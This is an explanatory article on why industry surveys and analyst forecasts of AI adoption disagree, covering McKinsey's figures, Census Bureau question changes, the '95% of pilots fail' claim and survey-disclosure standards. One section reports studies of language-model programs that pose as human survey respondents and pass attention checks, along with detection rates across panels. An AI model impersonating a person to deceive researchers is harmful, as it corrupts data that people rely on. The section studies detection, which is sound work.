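# Industry surveys and analyst forecasts as evidence about AI deployment

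## What are industry surveys and analyst forecasts?

An industry survey is a survey run or paid for by a company that sells a technology, advises on it, invests in it or sells research about it. An analyst forecast is a projection of a technology's future sales, users or value, usually made by a research firm, bank, consultancy or supplier. Much of what people believe about the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy comes from these two sources. Their figures often disagree with each other and with official statistics, and the official figures are not always better.

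There are at least four estimates of AI use at work for late 2025, and each measures something different. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, compares three of them: 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of US workers used it, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it. *AI at work but not at scale* (2025), by the consultancy McKinsey, reported 88%.

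| Figure | Share of what | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms that used AI in the previous two weeks, each firm counting once | Businesses, December 2025 |
| 41% | US workers who used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) in their jobs | Individuals, November 2025 |
| 78% | The US labour force working at firms that use AI | Executives, November 2025 |
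| 88% | Respondents who said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function | People in organisations worldwide, June and July 2025 |

A bank clerk who never opens the chatbot her employer pays for would count towards the 78% but not the 41%. Only the 88% comes from an industry survey. The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a fortnightly survey of firms that has covered AI since September 2023. The 41% comes from a survey of workers run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and the 78% comes from a survey of executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

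### What the figures measure

Deployment means the actual use of AI in work, including how many people use it, how often and for what. An insurer has deployed AI if its claims staff use a chatbot to draft letters every day. An insurer that bought licences nobody uses may well be included in the statistics, even though it has not deployed AI.

An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who say they use a technology, however little. The 18% is an adoption rate, so a shop whose owner asked ChatGPT for one slogan in the previous fortnight counts as much as a bank that screens every payment with machine learning. Adoption figures also depend on the period they cover. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an "adopter" permanently once it has paid for an AI service, so the number of adopters can never fall, even if half of them cancel. It counts a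 business as a "user" only if it pays during the period in question.

Intensity of use is how much people who use AI actually use it. About 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily in the week before the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

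Spending is what buyers pay. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey, found that 28% of respondents worked for organisations that put more than a tenth of their technology budget into AI. Market size is the same money counted as the total sales of every supplier in a category. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compendium from a university institute, gives annualised revenue in early 2026 of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, so a market made up only of companies that develop AI models came to some tens of billions of dollars. An analyst who also counts chips and data centres will report a much larger market, even though the number of users is the same.

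Business value is an estimate of the gains a technology brings its users, which hardly anyone can observe directly. One way to estimate these gains is to ask managers. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some contribution to operating profit. Another way is to ask the users themselves. The AI Index describes a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 2,000 people in early 2026 how much money would persuade them to give up all generative AI for a month. The average among US users was $125, which comes to about $172 billion a year for 115 million users, far more than the suppliers' US revenue. But the median user named only $11.40, so most of the total comes from a minority who named large sums. A figure of this kind is not a forecast of sales.

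Government statisticians tend to report different measures of AI deployment separately. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* has separate sections for the proportion of businesses using AI, the percentage of staff who use it, frequency of use, and spending. Press coverage often combines these measures under the word "adoption".

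### Populations, samples and weights

A survey's population is the whole group it is meant to describe. Its sample is the part of that group from which the surveyors collect answers, and a respondent is a person who answers, sometimes on behalf of thousands of colleagues. The BTOS population is US businesses with employees. The Census Bureau samples 1.2 million of them and contacts 200,000 at a time, and about 20,000 answered each of the last surveys of 2025. One person answers for each firm, and Allen notes that 10% or 11% of these respondents chose "do not know" when asked about AI.

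Weighting means letting some answers count for more than others. Write *a* = 1 for a firm that uses AI and *a* = 0 for one that does not, and let *e* be its number of employees. Then, over *N* firms:

- firm-weighted rate = (sum of *a*) ÷ *N*
- employment-weighted rate = (sum of *e* × *a*) ÷ (sum of *e*)

A survey's AI adoption rate depends on whether it weights responses by firm or by employment. If nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does, the firm-weighted rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%. The gap is smaller in real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports rates of 18% with firm weights and 32% with employment weights from BTOS responses for November 2025 to January 2026. The employment-weighted rate is higher because larger firms use AI more. Firms with 250 or more employees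 make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers, by Allen's figures, and 37% of them used AI by spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Weighting cannot correct every unrepresentative sample. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, a think-tank paper, cites economists who compared an earlier McKinsey figure of 72% with a BTOS figure of about 9%. They attributed the gap to McKinsey's use of a convenience sample (whoever was easy to reach), which included too many large corporations. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world output, which does not correct for company size.

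### Who publishes the figures

Suppliers have data on AI use and purchases, and they publish it to attract customers. Microsoft, which sells AI software and cloud computing, ranks countries by the share of people who use AI. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people use its Claude models for. Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software, produces a monthly index of AI purchases from its customers' payments.

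Consultancies sell advice on how to adopt AI. Two of the lead authors on McKinsey's 2026 report head QuantumBlack, the firm's AI business. KPMG, Deloitte and EY publish similar surveys. Research firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell market data and advice to both buyers and suppliers of technology. They commonly give away a headline total and a growth rate in a press release and charge for the tables behind them, so most people who quote a market forecast have never seen how the firm made it.

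Investors earn fees and hold stakes in the companies whose prospects they describe. Banks lend to those companies, help them raise money and write research for clients who trade their shares. Lobby groups are paid to exert influence on behalf of their members. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) is the fifth edition of a survey report from the Chamber's technology policy arm.

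The type of publisher is a poor guide to the quality of any one figure. Nathan Benaich runs the investment firm Air Street Capital, but his *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons available, and he warns readers not to average the percentages from McKinsey, Ramp and the Census Bureau. Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services, publishes *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which is a plain table of official results.

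### From report to citation

Most people encounter these numbers second or third hand, in less precise wording. McKinsey described its 88% as a share of survey respondents, but Mitchell (2025), in a trade news story published on 11 November 2025, *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*, wrote that "88 percent of organisations use AI in at least one business function". McKinsey's own publicity made the same change to an earlier figure when a chart summary, *Gen AI's broad reach*, described a share of respondents as "71 percent of companies".

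Compendiums from more neutral-sounding publishers often republish these survey figures. Stanford's AI Index still took its figures for organisational adoption from McKinsey in its 2026 edition, including the breakdowns by region, industry and business function. The chapter credits McKinsey and cautions that such self-reported results are "directional rather than comprehensive", but people who cite the figures seldom repeat that caution. The Product Impact Podcast, for example, told its audience that "the Stanford data" confirmed that 88% of organisations had adopted AI, which lent Stanford's authority to a consultancy's survey.

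Secondary sources also copy errors. The Index's list of highlights gives the share of organisations using generative AI as 70%, but its text and chart show 79%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing guide to the Index, repeats the 70% figure under the heading "Adoption is universal".

Policy papers also cite industry surveys. The Brookings paper reports a new survey with a representative sample, but its review of earlier evidence lists figures from KPMG, Deloitte, EY and the Chamber of Commerce alongside academic studies. Public institutions can also omit a qualifier when they cite a survey. Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its customer sample paid for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) described this as "more than half of all businesses", although the bank's own data series is labeled "Ramp Businesses". The BTOS rate for September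 was about 24%.

### What forecasters need deployment data for

Extrapolating AI revenue requires separate estimates of the number of paying customers and the amount each one pays. The adoption rate limits how much the number of customers can grow. If 88% of organisations already used AI and paid for it, that number could grow by at most 14%, and any further revenue growth would have to come from customers spending more. If the rate were instead 25%, as the BTOS found for US firms in the fortnight ending 1 November 2026, the number could still quadruple, though most of the firms not yet using AI are small and would buy little. As adoption nears its ceiling, how heavily organisations use AI matters more. McKinsey's headline adoption rate rose only from 88% to 89% between 2025 and 2026, while the share of AI-using organisations that were at least scaling the technology rose from 38% to 44%.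 Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, could justify the investment in AI by itself, in which case a count of adopters would be nearly useless for extrapolating revenue.

Deployment data also help establish when AI affects the economy, since AI cannot change output or jobs in firms that barely use it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compared two rounds of a BTOS question about AI's effect on a business's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of businesses reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, with little difference by firm size. These results are hard to reconcile with the Chamber of Commerce's announcement in October 2026 that AI use "is leading to small business job growth". In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine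 in ten executives likewise reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is unsurprising given only an hour and a half of use a week. The executives expected productivity gains averaging 1.4% over the following three years, but checking that forecast will require later data on use and output.

Predictions about adoption are easier to check. TechInformed reported on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 the forecast was nearly exact, with just over 20% of firms expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it.

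Deployment data are also the only way to settle whether AI is spreading slowly or quickly, and the answer can depend on the measure used. The AI Index states that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure counts any use by Americans aged 18 to 64. A few lines later, the same highlight gives a US figure of 28.3%, from Microsoft's estimates, without explaining why the two differ. Someone arguing that AI is spreading slowly could instead cite the 12% of workers who used it daily.

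Short series mislead in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data and claimed in its title that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. Willison redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). By then the Census Bureau had broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable, and the dip may or may not have been real. On the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

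## How is an industry survey about AI made, and where do errors enter?

Anyone who runs a survey has to decide whom to describe, find people to answer, write the questions, weight the answers and choose a headline result. Some of these decisions can shift the reported AI adoption rate by tens of percentage points. McKinsey's annual survey, the source of the 88% figure, is a useful example because McKinsey publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to trace most of these decisions.

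### Finding people to answer

Many industry surveys report on "organisations" without specifying which ones. Tinkoff and colleagues write that the 1,719 respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey, in 97 countries, represented the full range of regions, industries and company sizes. A sample can cover that full range without matching the actual proportions of firms. About 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, whereas firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of US firms. About a quarter worked in technology or professional services. Large firms and technology firms use AI more than others, so a sample like this raises the reported adoption rate.

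Surveyors often recruit business respondents from client lists, conferences or paid online panels. A consultancy's clients have already shown an interest in what it sells, and people who attend a talk on AI tend to come from firms that are trying it, so both methods raise the reported adoption rate. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. It reaches more kinds of people, but it also attracts some who will give whatever answer gets them paid.

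McKinsey invites executives and professionals to apply to its own survey panel through a website run by Savanta, a market research company. Members take surveys online, in English, and need not name their employer. In return, they see results early and can attend webcasts and join a private LinkedIn group. McKinsey has also invited any reader of its website to take a survey on AI. People who want a consultancy's research on technology probably work at firms that are more interested in technology than most, which again pushes the figure up.

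Errors can enter when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Someone whose company has a large AI project has more reason to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire about AI than someone whose company has none. McKinsey says the panel has more than 33,000 members, so if all of them received the 2026 survey, about 5% answered. About 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents (87%) used AI in their own jobs, compared with 41% of US workers in late 2025. Seniority may explain part of that gap, since 654 of the 1,490 were top executives.

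Tinkoff and colleagues checked whether changes in the sample could explain the changes in their results. They looked separately at the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026 and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that McKinsey's year-on-year changes are real. It is little evidence on whether the reported level is too high, because those 552 people were recruited in the same kind of way as the rest.

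### Screening questions and false answers

A screening question determines who may take a survey. Deloitte's blockchain surveys, for example, included only people who already knew something about the technology. If a surveyor excludes people who know nothing about AI, most of them will work at firms that don't use it, so the measured adoption rate will rise.

Filters within a survey cause a related error. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), the McKinsey edition with the 88% headline, reports that 38% of respondents whose organisations used AI said they had at least begun to scale it across the organisation. That is about 33% of all respondents. Other charts in the publication use the full sample, so neighbouring percentages may not be comparable.

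Screening also gives paid respondents a reason to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a study of suspicious respondents on online platforms by a researcher named Litman and colleagues. These respondents tended to answer yes, possibly because a yes is more likely to get them into further studies. Litman's team invited some of them to video interviews to check that they were real people, and found evidence of a global industry that fills in surveys for money.

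False yeses inflate a survey's result most when the true rate is low. Suppose that 10% of respondents say yes to everything. If 18% of firms actually use AI, the survey will show 26%. If 88% do, it will show 89%.

Some respondents may now be AI systems. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes surveys while posing as a person. One part reads the questions and imitates human typing and mouse movements. The other is a language model that receives an invented age, income and education and keeps a record of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading.

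Westwood showed that such a program can complete a survey, but not how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that a program would also have to join a panel, build a credible history and avoid detection over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely AI-written. The share was about 16% at a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool.

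An independent test produced higher figures. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents from seven online platforms. They kept the five detection tests that people almost always passed and AI agents often failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 11.8% on Cint, 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

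These rates include some false alarms. If every AI agent fails and 2.4% of people fail by mistake, then

- share of AI respondents = (failure rate − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%)

which gives about 4% for Prolific, 18% for Qualtrics and 40% for Mechanical Turk. These are rough figures, because the platform samples had only 76 to 205 respondents each. Some of those who failed may also have been people who pasted in text. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question.

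Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who failed their tests rated the use of AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. They did not test a survey of businesses, but the result suggests that fake respondents may inflate adoption rates, if they are also more willing to report that "their" company uses AI. The problem should be smaller for a panel like McKinsey's, since a webcast gives fraudsters little reason to take part.

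Cost currently limits this kind of fraud. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent whose designer knew all their tests. It escaped detection, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that this is little reassurance when the cost of running AI agents has been falling so quickly.

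### What counts as using AI

McKinsey's definition of AI use has become looser since the survey began. In 2017 an organisation counted only if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale, and 20% of respondents reported this. In 2018 an organisation counted if it had built one AI capability into a process or product, and the share rose to 47%. From 2020 McKinsey counted organisations that had adopted AI in at least one business function, and since 2025 it has counted those that regularly use it in at least one. The published chart joins these results into one line that rises from 20% to 89%.

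The 2017 definition is closer to what McKinsey now calls scaling. In 2026, 44% of AI users, or about 39% of all respondents, had at least begun scaling. On that rougher but fairer comparison, AI use has about doubled since 2017, whereas the chart shows it more than quadrupling.

A narrow definition makes a survey undercount AI use. For instance, the BTOS at first asked a narrower question, so some firms left out AI they used for office work.

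McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if it does so in "at least one business function", from a list of 11 that includes marketing, IT and human resources. In 2025 no function had a usage rate above 40%, and the lowest was 10%. The overall rate was 88% because different organisations used AI in different functions. A longer list would tend to raise the overall rate even if AI use stayed the same.

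Most business surveys let one person answer for the whole firm, and that person may not know how colleagues use AI. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. An executive who knows only about official purchases will report too little use. One who has just approved a small trial may report "regular use" when hardly anyone has tried the tool. These errors are probably largest in big organisations, where no one person knows what all the staff are doing.

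Several people from the same company may also answer. McKinsey doesn't require panel members to name their employers, so it would struggle to remove duplicates. A bank with five panel members could count five times, while a small shop probably wouldn't be counted at all. This is another reason why 88% of respondents does not mean 88% of organisations.

The wording of a question can change the answers considerably. Until 2025 McKinsey asked about the financial effects of individual uses of AI and combined the answers for each function. In 2026 it asked about each function directly. The share reporting that AI had raised revenue fell from 52–67%, depending on the function, to 23–37%, and the share reporting lower costs fell from 44–56% to 25–41%. More organisations were scaling AI by then, so its benefits are unlikely to have nearly halved. Most of the fall probably comes from the change of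 question, which Tinkoff and colleagues disclose.

Answers about the future are even less reliable. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. That gap is a reason for caution about the 39% who now expect a reduction in the following year.

### Weighting and the choice of headline

McKinsey's weighting by country made almost no difference to its headline figure. In 2025, 1,753 of 1,993 respondents reported regular AI use, or 88.0% before weighting. In 2026, 1,521 of 1,719 did, or 88.5% before weighting, and McKinsey published 89%.

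Weighting by company size would matter more. In 2026, 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI, compared with a third of those at smaller ones. Almost all firms have less than $1 billion in revenue, so a rate that counted every firm once would be close to a third, and probably lower, because most firms are much smaller than those in McKinsey's sample.

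The last decision is which result to put first. From its 2025 data, McKinsey could accurately have reported that 88% of respondents' organisations used AI, that a third were scaling it, or that about 6% had fully scaled it. McKinsey's lowest stage, "experimenting", covers "any use or early testing of AI", and 32% of the organisations counted as regular users were at that stage. Singla and colleagues say in their opening lines that most organisations are still at an early stage, but the 88% figure was repeated more widely than that qualification.

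### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

A survey can also make AI look less successful than it is. In August 2025, *Fortune* reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally and colleagues for Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Some news accounts gave other numbers.

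The 95% comes from a chart that shows how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI tool:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Challapally and colleagues subtracted the 5% of organisations that had succeeded with a task-specific AI tool from 100% and called the result a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". But 80% of organisations had never piloted such a tool, so they shouldn't count as failures. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate among them was 75%. For general-purpose chatbots, four in five organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The news story dropped the distinction between the two kinds of tool and changed "95% of organisations" to "95% of pilots".

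The paper uses the 5% figure inconsistently. In different places it is the share of pilots that earn millions, the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of large companies that have built AI into their work at scale. It would be a coincidence if all three were 5%.

Another result is hard to reconcile with any of them. Challapally and colleagues state that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. If so, the overall success rate must be between about 33% and 67%. But a table elsewhere labels nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments, in which case they would not be success rates.

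The sample is also very small. The authors base the chart on individual interviews covering 52 organisations, so 5% is only two or three organisations. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. This sample was not random, and the authors acknowledge that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from the rest. They call the figures only "directionally accurate".

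The report's definitions and measurements of success push its failure rate up. A note beside the chart requires users or executives to have reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix gives a different definition, which requires deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators, and says the researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot. The research ran only from January to June 2025, so a pilot that ended that spring could not have met this standard in time. The researchers acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems. Many companies also never measure the return on a piece of software, and the opening summary treats a lack of measurable profit as "zero return".

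Project NANDA has a stake in the subject, though a less obvious one than a software supplier's. It develops infrastructure that lets AI agents find each other and work together. Challapally and colleagues argue that existing tools fail because they don't remember or learn, that agents with memory will do better, and that NANDA is one of the frameworks that will determine which suppliers succeed. They also warn buyers that the time to choose is running out. A high failure rate for existing products supports their argument, but this doesn't show that they distorted their results.

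Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, argued that the evidence did not support the 95% figure. Defenders replied that other surveys had also found high failure rates. Two commonly quoted figures are 88%, from research by IDC with the computer maker Lenovo, and 42%, from S&P Global, another research firm. Neither confirms that 95% of organisations get no return, because they measure different things. The 88%, as people usually quote it, is the share of pilots that never reached production, and a tool can reach production without earning anything. The 42% is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects, but those companies could still profit from the rest.

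McKinsey's survey offers a better comparison because it asked about returns. In 2025, 39% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, far more than NANDA's 5%. But only about 6% attributed more than a twentieth of profit to AI and also described its value as "significant". That figure is close to NANDA's, so the result depends on how strictly success is defined. Neither survey examined company accounts, so both rest on what respondents believed. The defensible claim is that few organisations could point to large profits from AI by mid-2025, which is much weaker than the claim that nearly all their pilots had failed.

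### What a survey should disclose

Readers can make checks like these only if the survey's publisher describes its methods. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, has a detailed list of what to disclose. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) binds only AAPOR members, but the association expects all survey researchers to follow it. The table applies some of the code's main requirements to the two surveys.

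| Requirement | Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey, 2026) | Challapally and colleagues (NANDA, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran and paid for the survey | McKinsey; no outside sponsor named | Project NANDA; no funder named |
| Exact wording of the questions | For a few questions, but only a definition for the headline figure | Interview questions, but not the conference survey |
| How respondents were found | No description | Four unnamed conferences; no account of how the 52 organisations were chosen |
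| Dates and number of respondents | Yes | Yes |
| Weighting | By country's share of world output | No description |
| Precision of the results | No margin of error or explanation | A mention of confidence intervals, but none printed |
| Limitations | No general statement | A detailed list |

The survey with the weaker headline figure has the fuller list of limitations. Disclosing limitations lets readers find errors but doesn't prevent them, and most people who repeated the 95% figure had probably never seen the appendix.

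AAPOR also requires researchers to state whether they chose respondents at random from a known list or let people volunteer. Ordinary margins of error assume random selection. For a volunteer sample, researchers may publish a measure of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind it, and otherwise they must state that they have none. Reporting "1,719 respondents, plus or minus 2.4 points" for a panel that people apply to join would therefore be misleading, because the margin would account for chance variation in who was sampled but not for the larger problem of who applied.

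Researchers must also disclose any payment to respondents, any eligibility requirements and their checks for fraudulent answers. If they used AI to generate answers, they must say so, and they may not call purely AI-generated data a survey. They don't have to include full details of the screening procedure when they publish, but they must supply them within 30 days of a request. These details are worth requesting for a figure on AI adoption, because a single screening question can remove most of the firms that don't use AI.

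A survey of firms should also break down its results by number of employees and give the number of respondents in each group. Readers could then reweight the results to match the real mix of company sizes and recalculate the adoption rate. McKinsey publishes some results by revenue, which allows only a rough version of that correction. AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose group sizes on request for any breakdown they publish, but it doesn't require them to break down results by number of employees.

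## Why do surveys disagree about how many firms use AI?

Government and academic surveys disclose most of what AAPOR's code requires, but their adoption rates still differ widely. In 2025 the economists Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto reviewed 16 surveys of AI use at work in the United States. Allen reports that the estimates for mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Yotzov and colleagues report that estimates across recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten.

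The three US surveys that Allen compares come from a statistical agency, a group of academic economists and a central bank. None of these sells AI, so the differences between the surveys come mostly from their methods, not from a wish to sell it.

### Three surveys of one economy

| | BTOS | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | US Census Bureau | Bick, Blandin and Deming | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
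| Who answers | One person per firm, in any role | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Senior executives |
| Responses | About 20,000 a fortnight | 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter | 1,032 in November 2025 |
| What they answer | Whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Which of seven kinds of AI technology the firm uses |
| What the result counts | Firms, each once | Workers | Firms, in proportion to their employees |
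| Result, late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% |

The worker survey has the simplest question, but the answers still depend on what respondents are asked first. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which half the respondents were first asked whether they had heard of generative AI. The other half went straight to the question about use, and more of them reported using it. Some people in the first half may have guessed that answering "never heard of it" would let them skip further questions. The researchers now weight their results to correct for this.

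The respondents also come from an online panel, and people who take surveys online may use AI more than others. The evidence on this is mixed. Bick and colleagues ran a similar survey in Europe and compared it with an official household survey. The two differed by three or four percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by about 10 in Germany and 12 in Italy. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that a face-to-face survey of about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in 35 European countries found only 12% using generative AI for their jobs. But most of those interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the sample included several poorer countries, so the low figure doesn't show that the online surveys are wrong.

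In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a firm counts as an AI user if the executive ticks any item on a list that includes language models, machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". The 78% is the share of the labour force employed at such firms, not the share of firms. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), who work on the survey, missed this distinction when they described the result for the Atlanta Fed as "78 percent of US firms".

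### The Census Bureau changes its question

From September 2023, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by the autumn of 2025. In November 2025, the Census Bureau replaced the phrase with "any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question the same. In the first survey with the new wording, 17.3% said yes.

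This was close to a natural experiment, though the two questions never ran side by side. A government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Real growth during that gap could explain only a small part of the jump of about seven points, because the rate on the old question had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about half a point every six weeks.

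It isn't clear whether the Census Bureau meant to ask such a narrow question. Allen writes that its economists worded the original question conservatively, to pick up significant uses of AI. Bick and colleagues note that the bureau's explanation of the change suggests it wanted to capture AI use more broadly all along.

The new wording raised reported AI use by a much larger proportion in some industries than in others. Among the five large industries Allen examined, the relative increase was smallest in professional services (47%, up 10.6 points to about 33%) and largest in manufacturing (159%, up 7.5 points to about 12%). A likely reason is that a law firm's paperwork is the service it sells, so a lawyer who drafted contracts with ChatGPT could already say yes to the old question, while a furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write job adverts would have said no.

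The ranking of industries by AI use changed less than the gaps between them. EIG, a US think tank that compared the September and November surveys, found that even in the information sector, more than six in ten businesses still reported no AI use.

The change also altered the relationship between AI use and firm size. On the old question, firms with one to four employees had above-average rates. Bick and colleagues calculate that excluding firms with fewer than ten employees would have lowered the rate for early 2025 from 7.0% to 6.3%. On the new question, the same exclusion raises the November rate from 17.3% to 19.4%. Multiplying the old series by 1.7 therefore doesn't make it comparable with the new one. It would put manufacturing at 8% and professional services at 38%, compared with 12% and 33% on the new question.

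Firms report still more AI use when the question is more detailed. In the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau added a supplement that listed 18 AI technologies, and 8.8% of firms reported using at least one in production, compared with 5.0% on the standard question at the time. The list accounts for only part of the difference, because the supplement asked about a six-month period and the standard question asked about two weeks.

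A second supplement, two winters later, covered the tasks of individual workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some firms used AI in a business function but not in workers' tasks, so the share with either kind of use must have been above 23%. A respondent who knows that the office manager uses ChatGPT may not count that as use by the business.

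The rate has risen steadily under the new question. It reached 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied. The Census Bureau then changed the wording again to comply with an executive order. On 19 October it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". As Willison notes, it also supplied new examples, such as generative SI for marketing, product design or coding.

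An unfamiliar name might lower the rate, and better examples might raise it. The next two surveys gave rates of 24.2% and 25.0%, so either neither effect is visible yet or the two cancel out. The rate had been rising by about a third of a percentage point every two weeks, which puts 24.2% slightly below trend, but in February it had fallen by more than a point in two weeks with no change of wording.

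### The comparison with Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey of firms that has covered AI since 2021. In 2025 it reached 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. The respondent, normally the person responsible for IT, sees a list of eight AI technologies, and the firm counts as a user if it uses any of them for any purpose. Firms that use AI then say what they use it for.

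Bick and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much the old BTOS question had missed. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI for some purpose, but only 4% used it in production. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), 35% of the firms that used AI used it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting.

The comparison also explained why surveys of workers and firms seemed to disagree about whether Europe or the United States used AI more. In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the six European countries surveyed. Yet in the main surveys of firms in 2025, Europe appeared far ahead, with 20% of firms using AI against 7% in the United States. On the one measure that both firm surveys shared, use in production, the United States led by 7% to 4%.

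Across European countries, the share of firms that use AI in production is a good predictor of the share that use it for anything (correlation 0.86). Bick and colleagues projected from this relationship that 34% of US firms would have reported some use of AI in early 2025. More than six months later, the new BTOS question produced only half that figure.

Several differences between the European and US surveys may help explain why their results disagree. The European survey leaves out the smallest firms, but excluding them from the US data too still leaves a wide gap between the projected rate of 30% and the measured rate of 19.4%. The European survey also lists technologies that respondents might not otherwise think of as AI. It covers whatever the firm currently uses, so a firm that last used AI a month ago would count in Europe but not in the United States. Finally, an IT manager answering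 the European survey probably knows more about the firm's software than the person who responds to the Census Bureau's email.

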